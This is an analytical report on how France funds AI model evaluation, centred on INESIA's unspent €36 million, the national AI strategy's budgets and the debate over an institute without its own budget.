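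Another programme in this phase ran about a dozen "AI Challenges", in which companies and public bodies sponsored the development of AI tools for their own needs. The DGE later found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The auditors link this to a lack of rigorous evaluation of the tools' robustness. Evaluation may therefore affect whether spending on AI development produces anything useful, as well as how safe the results are.

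### The second phase, 2023 to 2025

In November 2021 the government announced €2.1 billion for the second phase, including €1.5 billion from the state. Pressure on public finances reduced the state's share to €1.055 billion, all of it from France 2030. The arrival of ChatGPT also forced the government to find money for generative AI, which its original plan had not covered.

The €1.1 billion usually quoted for this phase is the programmed amount. By 30 June 2025, with six months left, the state had committed €830 million and paid €289 million. The auditors' spending rate of 35% is the share of committed money that the state had paid. Those payments were 27% of the programmed amount.

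The table shows the amounts as of that date, in millions of euros. It lists model evaluation separately from the group of measures it belongs to.

| Use | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 687.9 | 525.4 | 136.3 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136.2 | 109.2 | 50.2 |
| Embedded, low-energy and trustworthy AI, without model evaluation | 185.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |
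| Evaluation and security of models | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption by companies | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **1,055.1** | **829.6** | **289.3** |

The largest single item was €360 million for nine "AI clusters", university centres that combine research and teaching. Another €200 million was for training people in AI skills. In the generative AI group, €58 million went to shared resources such as open models, and €40 million to an extension that more than tripled the power of the Jean Zay public supercomputer.

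By mid-2025, the state had paid almost all of the Jean Zay money, but only 15% of what it had committed to the rest of the generative AI group. Buying a machine is evidently much quicker than selecting projects and hiring people, which puts evaluation at a disadvantage because it depends mostly on staff.

### The €36 million set aside for INESIA

The fourth row of the table concerns INESIA's funding. The strategy's list of measures includes INESIA by name, and the Cour des comptes gives €36 million as the programmed budget for "evaluation and security of models", the measure that creates the institute. The SGDSN and the DGE were in charge of the measure, but nobody had yet chosen the operator, the body that would distribute the money.

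The senators' tables of the SGDSN's budget could not have shown this amount, because it was France 2030 money. The government did plan dedicated funding for INESIA, but in mid-2025 the state had committed none of the €36 million, so INESIA lacked money it could use.

The planned amount was fairly generous by earlier French standards, at more than twice the €15 million that the AI Commission suggested in 2024 for an evaluation ecosystem. It would also pay for about nine years of the members' own work, if that work costs around €4 million a year.

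It would be unfair to read much into the lack of commitments for evaluation in June 2025, because INESIA was then only five months old and France 2030 is slow with almost everyone. The AI clusters waited three years from the first announcement to the first commitments. The plan's executive committee and then the Prime Minister must approve any investment decision above €15 million, which takes several months. Still, evaluation was the only one of the seven measures in its group without any commitment, and it accounted for the group's entire €36 million shortfall.

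The government has also cut or cancelled spending it had already planned. It reduced the budget of a scheme to help companies adopt AI from €25 million to €10 million. It cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital education after more than two years of preparation, even though a Prime Minister had announced its launch.

Inria's €13.5 million evaluation programme, launched in September 2026, may be the first part of the €36 million, since both come from France 2030 and have the same subject, and Inria is a member of INESIA. If the programme is part of that sum, €22.5 million would remain for other work, such as testing tools, computing or staff at the other three members. But the programme could have come from a later allocation. It is small enough not to need the Prime Minister's approval, which may have helped it start before anything larger.

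### The auditors on trust and safety

The Cour des comptes was fairly positive about French work on trustworthy AI. France had won a part in all five European calls for AI testing facilities. Four of the facilities cover health, farming and food, local services, and manufacturing. Developers can use them to test their systems and check whether they comply with the law, and start-ups pay nothing. The French state budgeted €7.4 million for the four, committed all of it, and had paid €5.8 million by mid-2025. The fifth, with €24.9 million, develops new types of chip and has little to do with evaluating models.

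Adding the four facilities to INESIA's €36 million gives €43.4 million for evaluation in a broad sense, or 4.1% of the second phase. Evaluation received 2.0% of the money actually paid, and that 2.0% all went to the facilities. Some other research on trustworthy AI is part of larger programmes, and the accounts do not list it separately.

The auditors also discussed the misuse of AI for disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and new weapons. They wanted the government to turn INESIA into something concrete and to develop an international strategy on trustworthy AI, including technical standards, but they did not propose a budget for either. They reasoned in part that public distrust could hold back the use of AI. In a survey they cited, 64% of French people had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy.

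The auditors mainly criticized other parts of the strategy. Only 1% of second-phase funding went to helping companies adopt AI, and none went to using AI in public services. INESIA's planned budget was more than three times the budget for adoption by companies, although the auditors considered adoption one of the strategy's central aims.

### The third phase and the €655 million

The government announced a third phase in February 2025. Its four priorities were computing, talent, wider use of AI and the means to build trustworthy AI. The auditors found the amounts announced by autumn 2025 far below those of the earlier phases. The main ones were:

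- **AI pioneers:** €100 million for ambitious projects in strategic industries.
- **Cloud services:** €100 million, which the government's cloud strategy already included.
- **Computing capacity:** €70 million, also from the cloud strategy.
- **Research chairs:** €40 million, postponed from the second phase.
- **Chips and related software:** €25 million.

These add up to €335 million, of which €210 million was in earlier plans. None of the five is for evaluation.

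Bpifrance is to invest €10 billion by 2029, mostly by supporting AI companies. This is public money, but a bank that buys shares expects to get its money back, while research grants are not repaid. Including the €10 billion in the strategy's total would make the state's spending look about ten times larger than it is.

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI in a social media video, as franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026) reported. VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, began the next day. The auditors had complained that waiting for events like VivaTech to confirm decisions slowed the strategy down.

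The money is to come from France 2030. Borsa Italiana's *Francia* quotes Lecornu as saying that the money would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. Evaluation and safety are not on this list, although research could include them. Lecornu gave no amount for any of these uses.

He also announced an AI assistant for about a million state employees. Stanciuc's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (2026) includes it in the €655 million, while Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) presents it separately, as part of modernising the state. Xinhua is more likely to be right, because the auditors explain that France 2030 does not normally pay for AI in public services.

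The spending period is uncertain too. ABC Color's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026) describes the investment as running until 2030, but this may only reflect the name of the plan. If the state spends the money evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, it comes to about €146 million a year, roughly half of the €280 million a year that the state committed in the second phase. The €655 million is on top of other funding, so total spending may not have fallen, but the increase is smaller than the announcement suggests.

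### AI in the 2027 budget bill

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October 2026, and Boero could not clearly identify the €655 million in it. The part of the budget that funds France 2030 is divided into programmes by type of support, such as research or strategic investment, not by technology. The government could therefore have kept the plan and included money for AI in the bill without anyone outside the government being able to recognise it.

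The €655 million might also be additional for AI but not for France 2030 as a whole. The government has already moved money within the €54 billion plan, and in 2023 it cut the AI strategy's funding this way. If Lecornu was promising AI a larger share of the same plan, the bill would not need any new money. A third possibility is that the government still had to find part of the sum.

Parliament can follow some of the spending through the quarterly financial reports it receives from the SGPI, but the budget bill alone does not show which explanation is right. In April 2023 the Cour des comptes recommended a single budget document covering all AI policy. By late 2025 the government had only partly followed this advice. The auditors now want a general secretariat for AI under the Prime Minister, responsible for one interministerial AI budget. Such a budget would show where the €655 million is,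 and could also show what happened to INESIA's €36 million.

### The €200 million cybersecurity plan

France 2030 also funds the cybersecurity plan of April 2026, which allocates €130 million to defensive AI and the remaining €70 million to secure technologies and the French cybersecurity industry. According to Le Monde Informatique, part of the €70 million will go to telecoms security and encryption that can resist quantum computers.

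Some of the €130 million may pay for AI to test other software, for example through continuous audits of government systems connected to the internet, but this would not count as evaluation of AI.

The €655 million may include the €130 million. Both are extra money for AI from France 2030, and Lecornu announced them only two months apart, so adding them could count the same money twice. The plan also has no published period, so an annual amount can't be calculated reliably.

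### Evaluation as a share of AI spending

A percentage is useful only to the extent that its two numbers are comparable, so the table shows, for each number, who pays, when, for what, and how certain the money is.

| Comparison | Share | Payer | Period | Purpose | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA's €36 million and the second phase (€1,055 million) | 3.4% | Same | Same on paper | Part of the same strategy | Both planned amounts |
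| Inria's €13.5 million and the second phase | 1.3% | Same | Different | Research on evaluation, against all AI policy | Launched programme, against a plan |
| Inria's €13.5 million and the €655 million | 2.1% | Same | Probably similar | Research on evaluation, against several uses | Launched programme, against an announcement |
| Inria's €13.5 million and the €130 million for defensive AI | 10% | Same | Unknown | Related but different | Launched programme, against an allocation |
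| Inria's €13.5 million and the €109 billion | 0.012% | Mostly different | Different | Different | Launched programme, against pledges |

The 3.4% for the second phase is the best-matched comparison, since both amounts come from the same accounts. It is good evidence of how much importance the government gave evaluation when it planned its spending, but it doesn't show what evaluators received, because the corresponding share of committed money in June 2025 was zero.

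Inria's €13.5 million programme is 1.3% of the total, or 1.2% if the total is rounded up to €1.1 billion. This comparison is weaker because the programme started nine months after the second phase was due to end, so it may belong to a different budget. If it does come out of the €36 million, then 1.3 percentage points of the planned 3.4% had been assigned to a programme by September 2026.

The €13.5 million for evaluation is about 2% of the €655 million, whether it is part of that total (2.1%) or comes on top of it (2.0%). The lack of a published breakdown matters more, because the €655 million could contain more money for evaluation, in which case 2% is too low. The government could also spend less than it announced, as it did in both earlier phases.

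France 2030 gives AI for cyber defence roughly ten times as much money as Inria's evaluation programme. This is a useful indication of priorities, since the Prime Minister's office oversees both. But building and installing security tools across the government costs more than studying test methods, so the difference does not by itself mean that evaluation is underfunded.

If Inria's programme lasts four to six years, it comes to €2.3 million to €3.4 million a year. That is 0.8% to 1.2% of the €280 million that the state committed each year in the second phase, and 1.5% to 2.3% of the €146 million a year that the €655 million might provide.

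All of these shares leave out the work that INESIA's members pay for themselves. Adding the central estimate of about €4 million a year brings the total for evaluation to roughly €6.6 million, or 2.4% of the second phase's annual commitments. The low and high estimates give a range of 1.3% to 4.6%. These percentages are probably a little too high, because the evaluation figure now includes spending from the members' ordinary budgets, while the figure for all AI spending leaves out what other ministries spend on AI from theirs.

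The total could be much larger. By the end of 2024, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI across France 2030, and INESIA's €36 million would be 1.1% of that, but the €3.4 billion includes technologies that AI depends on, such as cloud services, electronics, mobile networks and energy. Most military spending is also outside the second phase. The armed forces ministry has spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects, and a classified supercomputer that opened in September 2025 cost €600 million.

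Evaluation probably accounts for 1% to 5% of what the French state spends on AI, or less than 3% if military spending is included. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI and on how many people INESIA's members assign to it.

Inria's programme is about 0.012% of the €109 billion of AI investment announced in 2025, or one euro in 8,000. The programme is a public research grant, while the €109 billion is a collection of pledges, mostly for buildings and chips, with dates that run from 2025 to 2035. An annual version of this ratio would be meaningless because the two amounts don't cover a common period.

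The auditors also wrote that the state alone could not finance the data centres AI needs, and that private involvement should probably be limited in some questions about the governance of trustworthy AI. On that view, private companies should pay for most of the infrastructure and the state for most of the independent oversight. The 0.012% share partly reflects this division, so it would be small even if the government funded evaluation well.

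Measuring how much private investors care about testing would require comparing the €109 billion with private spending on evaluation, such as what Mistral and other developers spend on evaluating their own models. No total for this spending exists for France. Many of the investors, such as Brookfield and Digital Realty, do not develop models and would have little reason to test any.

The cost of evaluation depends more on how many new models appear, how capable they are and how long each test takes than on spending on data centres. A campus twice as large does not produce twice as many models to test, and much of its capacity will serve customers who use existing ones. Cancelling the whole UAE campus would raise Inria's share of the remaining pledges to as much as 0.023% without giving INESIA any more engineers.

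## Arguments for and against an institute without its own budget

Few people have publicly debated the French government's decision to give INESIA no budget of its own. One of the clearest exchanges took place on 18 March 2025, when Clara Chappaz, the minister who had announced INESIA, answered questions from the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee.

In the transcript of the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025), Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR party, asked what resources the institute would have. She feared a "petit observatoire" (small observatory) too weak to counter the information warfare of the great powers. Chappaz replied that the government had preferred to pool the strengths of existing institutes rather than create another structure "avec le coût budgétaire associé" (with the associated budget cost).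 Chappaz gave no staffing or funding figures.

D'Intorni had also warned that AI could become a pretext for uncontrolled public spending. Her two concerns conflict, and Chappaz addressed only the cost.

### Starting with existing experts

Chappaz told the committee that the member bodies could already evaluate models' security, transparency and compliance with the AI Act. LNE alone had done 1,500 evaluations. A new agency would have needed a legal text, a director and months of recruitment before it could start testing.

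The members did start quickly on joint testing, and France took part in tests with foreign institutes during INESIA's first six months. But INESIA took more than 22 months to release its own first publications, and a new agency could well have hired a team and published a report in that time.

The publication date is an imperfect measure of speed. INESIA tests models for national security risks, so the SGDSN may have received results long before the public did, and some may never be published. But on the public evidence, the head start was much smaller than Chappaz's argument implied.

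ANSSI can work fast on its usual subjects. By 4 December 2026 it had published an opinion on what recent AI advances meant for cryptography, only days after the results appeared. Comparing INESIA with this is a little unfair, because commenting on other people's results takes far less time than designing and running tests. Still, the example suggests that existing experts respond fastest when a question is part of their normal job, and AI evaluation may not be part of it yet.

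### Testing for national security risks

Chappaz said that INESIA's members could assess "régalienne" security, meaning security that concerns the state's core functions, such as defence and policing. She did not explain why this favoured existing bodies, but the likely reason is that testers may need classified information, for example to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. ANSSI already employs people with security clearance, while a new agency would have had to wait for background checks.

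ANSSI also knows how real attackers behave. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told the same committee in May 2025 that ANSSI identifies the techniques typical of each group of attackers and shares information with the intelligence services and the armed forces' cyber command (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2025). He mentioned attacks on wind turbines and small dams in 2023 and 2024, and said attackers had tried and failed to sabotage wastewater plants to pollute the Seine during the Paris Olympics.

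This kind of experience should help testers choose realistic tasks. For example, INESIA's test on a replica road tunnel involved the same sort of industrial equipment as the attacks Strubel described.

An independent institute could get much of this benefit by borrowing ANSSI engineers and applying for its own clearances. It might also publish more, because a security service has good reasons to keep its methods secret. The case for relying on existing bodies is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and weapons, and much weaker for the reliability of ordinary AI products, which LNE can test without access to state secrets.

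### Avoiding duplication

Campus France describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main French specialists already working in the field. The government could reasonably worry that a separate institute would compete with them. France has a limited number of people who can test advanced models, so a new employer would probably have recruited many of them from Inria, LNE and ANSSI and added few testers to the country's total.

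The testing tool PANAME is a good example of the benefits of pooling. Inria, ANSSI and PEReN built it with the data protection authority, so none of them had to build a complete tool alone.

Four bodies under one name can still duplicate each other's work, though. Someone has to decide who does what, and neither steering service has full authority over all four. According to ANSSI, one of INESIA's priorities for 2027 is closer ties with France's other AI evaluators. INESIA evidently sees a need for more coordination, nearly two years after the government created it for that purpose.

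### A year of budget cuts

The coordination model was politically easier in early 2025. A Sénat opinion on that year's budget bill warned that an €8 million cut at the SGDSN would affect ANSSI and Viginum, and ministers would have found it hard to open a new agency while cutting the SGDSN's budget. Chappaz's remark about cost is close to this argument, although she did not mention the cuts.

However, the members still have to bear the cost. If their work for INESIA costs around €4 million a year, ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN have to find most of that by cutting other work. They can also reduce their contributions without anyone announcing a cut to INESIA. ANSSI postponed an AI laboratory for lack of money before INESIA existed, and it could make the same choice again.

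A separate budget line can protect a small service. Viginum's non-staff credits rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, while ANSSI's fell by about an eighth. This single example is weak evidence, and a visible budget line is also easier for a finance ministry to cut.

Money earmarked for INESIA is not necessarily safe either. The government planned €36 million for INESIA in France 2030 but had still not committed it in mid-2025. The auditors' report, available from Vie publique, found that the priorities, budget and timetable of that phase of the AI strategy had all changed greatly since the first announcements. The planned €36 million also weakens the argument from budget cuts, because the government had evidently found room for INESIA in its plans but had not decided to release the money.

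Some countries gave their institutes budgets, including Canada, which committed C$50 million over five years, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

### Recruitment and pay

If INESIA needs a specialist, for example in biology, one of its members has to create or free up a post, and that member may have more urgent vacancies to fill. Two people who run the same tests may also have different contracts and salaries because they work for different bodies.

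No minister or deputy seems to have made this argument about INESIA in detail, so it is mostly an inference from the institute's legal form. D'Intorni told Chappaz, though, that French talent was leaving for Silicon Valley because of a lack of investment. AI developers compete for the same people as evaluators and can usually pay much more than a government.

Even with its own budget, INESIA could not hire staff without enough room under the state's job ceilings and either a legal personality or a host willing to hire on its behalf. An institute with €5 million a year and ordinary civil service pay could still hardly match the salaries at a leading AI company.

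INESIA could offer interesting work and a stable team. The present arrangement makes it harder to keep the team stable, because a member organisation can reassign its staff whenever it needs them elsewhere.

### Competition with the members' main duties

The best evidence for competing duties comes from ANSSI. Strubel told deputies in May 2025 that the main challenge for French cybersecurity was scale. He said the state was fairly good at protecting ministries and strategic companies, and now had to extend at least basic protection to the whole economy and local authorities.

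Much of this work has yet to begin because it depends on the bill that applies the EU's NIS 2 directive in France. The Sénat passed the bill in March 2025, but the Assemblée nationale had not debated it in full session by mid-October 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*), almost two years after the EU's deadline. Once the bill becomes law, ANSSI will have thousands more companies to oversee, and INESIA has no staff of its own that it could keep off that work.

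The government could reply that AI evaluation is now part of ANSSI's main job. ANSSI can't advise ministries on AI agents without knowing how those agents fail, and it can't prepare for AI-assisted attacks without measuring what models can do. This is a good argument for having ANSSI test models, but its managers would still have to decide what to do when a hospital is under cyberattack and the same engineers are due to finish an evaluation.

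LNE faces a different conflict, because time spent on INESIA may reduce its income from clients. Inria's researchers have more freedom to choose their subjects, but many depend on project grants tied to specific goals. Inria's €13.5 million programme should make evaluation more attractive to them, and may bring more people to INESIA than a small central budget would.

### The August 2026 tender

ANSSI's request for outside help bears on several of these arguments. La Lettre reported on 25 August 2026 that the agency had issued a tender, linked to a working group called Sepia, for a second expert opinion ("contre-expertise") on its approach to its planned evaluations. ANSSI was in heavy demand at the time to assess products and systems that contain AI.

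A critic could take the tender as evidence that the coordination model had failed. Chappaz had said the members could already do this work. Nearly nineteen months after INESIA's launch, one of them was paying an outsider to check its method, even though Inria and LNE were supposed to be its partners in this field.

A more favourable explanation is at least as likely. To ask for a second opinion, ANSSI must already have had its own approach, and close partners are not the best people to review it. Agencies that write tests for others to rely on should have those tests checked. The tender also seems to concern products that contain AI, which may have little to do with INESIA's work on the most advanced models.

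The tender is therefore fairly good evidence that ANSSI was overloaded, but weak evidence that it lacked skill. It also shows a practical advantage of this arrangement, because ANSSI could buy the expertise itself, presumably at its own expense, without waiting for INESIA to have a budget.

### Computing power and access to models

INESIA has to use other organisations' computers. At the March 2025 hearing, Chappaz mentioned two public supercomputers for research, Jean Zay and Alice Recoque. The latter is a planned €300 million machine with French and European funding. INESIA's members can probably use such machines to test models that anyone can download, but they have to share the machines with other researchers and may have to wait.

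An institute with money can pay to use models that run only on their developers' servers. Whatever its budget, though, it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before its release or without its usual safeguards. Testers need a version without those safeguards to find out what the model could do if someone misused it.

INESIA's legal form may make such agreements harder. A developer sharing an unreleased model will want a confidentiality contract, which INESIA cannot sign. ANSSI or Inria could sign instead, but the developer might then have to agree to let staff from the other members take part. This is an inference, as neither the developers nor INESIA's members have publicly described such negotiations.

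A separate budget would help INESIA pay for computing time and usage fees. A legal right to test models or a firm promise from developers would do more to give it early access.

### What Parliament can see

D'Intorni's question illustrates the difficulty. The deputy asked the responsible minister in a public hearing what resources the institute would have, and the minister gave no figure. Senators Cadic and Vallet had already complained that the SGDSN's staff costs were hard to read.

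Parliament has other ways to find out what INESIA spends. Deputies can put written questions to ministers, committees can call the heads of ANSSI and Inria, and the Cour des comptes can examine the accounts. The Cour des comptes revealed the planned €36 million. But these all depend on someone asking, whereas a budget line would appear every year.

It is reasonable to keep some of INESIA's work secret, such as its questions on biological and chemical weapons. But sensitivity is a poor reason to withhold the institute's total cost, since the government publishes a yearly figure for Viginum, whose work is also sensitive.

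The SGDSN and the DGE could solve this problem without a separate budget for INESIA by publishing an annual estimate of the staff time and money each member contributes. This would take little effort and leave the four employers and their budgets as they are.

### The DGE's two roles

The DGE helps steer INESIA, which evaluates AI, while also promoting the French AI industry and leading the search for data-centre sites. The objection to this dual role is separate from the one about the lack of a budget, because a well-funded institute could still answer to a ministry that wants the industry to grow.

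A year before INESIA existed, Milo Rignell of the Institut Montaigne argued that governments competing in AI would be tempted to play down its risks. His argument was general, but applying it to the DGE is a natural inference.

At the March 2025 hearing, Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that the EU had weakened its AI rules in 2023 and 2024, partly under pressure from big American technology companies and partly at the request of the French developer Mistral. He asked why France had pushed for weaker rules. Chappaz answered that France had always wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself.

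Chappaz's role illustrates the tension between promoting AI companies and evaluating their models. She was a junior minister in the economy ministry, to which the DGE belongs. In a single hearing she defended INESIA, praised Mistral as a French champion, promoted the €109 billion of investment and promised to apply the AI Act in a way that favoured innovation. None of this was improper for a minister responsible for AI, but she would also have had to explain any INESIA report that found a serious flaw in a Mistral model.

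Such a report would also be awkward for other parts of the state, such as the public bank Bpifrance, which is Mistral's partner in the Fouju campus. The DGE is not known to have blocked, delayed or softened a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of it if it had, because INESIA has no published rules on who sees its findings before release.

One argument for involving the DGE is that it knows companies. INESIA needs developers to cooperate, and a French start-up may be more willing to hand over its system to a ministry it already deals with than to a security service. The DGE can also tell evaluators which products are about to reach the market and which parts of the AI Act firms find hardest to follow. The economy ministry's statement that support for innovation must go hand in hand with anticipating risks is about as close as the government has come to making this argument.

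Industrial policy also gives the DGE a reason to want honest tests. The auditors thought weak evaluation had already hurt the uptake of tools from the state's "AI Challenges". A ministry that wants French AI to sell abroad has little to gain from a test that foreign buyers do not believe. But that interest is long-term, and a minister may care more about avoiding a bad headline in the week of a large investment.

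The SGDSN provides some balance, since it has no industry to promote and it published INESIA's cybersecurity report on its own website. But if it were in sole charge, INESIA would probably become more secretive and pay less attention to the reliability of everyday products.

Some commercial interests would remain if the DGE were removed. Inria helps choose which AI companies receive state support under the AI pioneers call, and LNE earns money from firms whose products it tests. A dedicated budget could even increase the DGE's influence if the money came through the economy ministry.

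A narrower remedy would let both steering services choose subjects but give them no power over results. INESIA could publish its test methods in advance, release results on French and foreign models in the same form, and let the SGDSN withhold only details that would endanger security. If INESIA then reported weaknesses in a French model as plainly as in an American one, the objection would be much weaker.

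### The presidential meetings of October and November 2026

Macron had two recent opportunities to change INESIA's status. One was on 14 October 2026, when he devoted an entire meeting of the defence council, which consists of the president and the ministers responsible for security, to AI. His office now ranked AI as a strategic field alongside nuclear energy and space. The council was to set French priorities at national and European level, according to *Макрон созвал совет по нацбезопасности из-за ИИ* (Balakirev, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti that relays Le Figaro. Macron's office said it had planned the meeting months earlier and not in response to recent cyberattacks on France.

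Defence councils meet behind closed doors, so the lack of any announcement about INESIA does not rule out a decision. AI's ranking as a strategic field strengthens the argument for putting evaluation close to the SGDSN.

On 9 November Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the Élysée to discuss AI security, as Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported. The meeting led to a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Shared technical standards, test tools and methods would support the framework and keep pace with the models.

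The declaration also called for quick results on incident reporting and for rigorous evaluation standards. Both are close to INESIA's plans for 2027. The preamble credits several earlier initiatives, including the Seoul summit's safety commitments, but does not mention INESIA.

Neither meeting seems to have changed how INESIA works. Four weeks after the Élysée meeting, ANSSI still listed the same four members and two steering services, and announced no new money. The Paris Call could help INESIA if developers honour it by giving evaluators better access to their models. It will also require people to write the common standards and build the tools. Unless the government funds new posts, France's share of that work will probably fall to the engineers and researchers who already run INESIA's tests.
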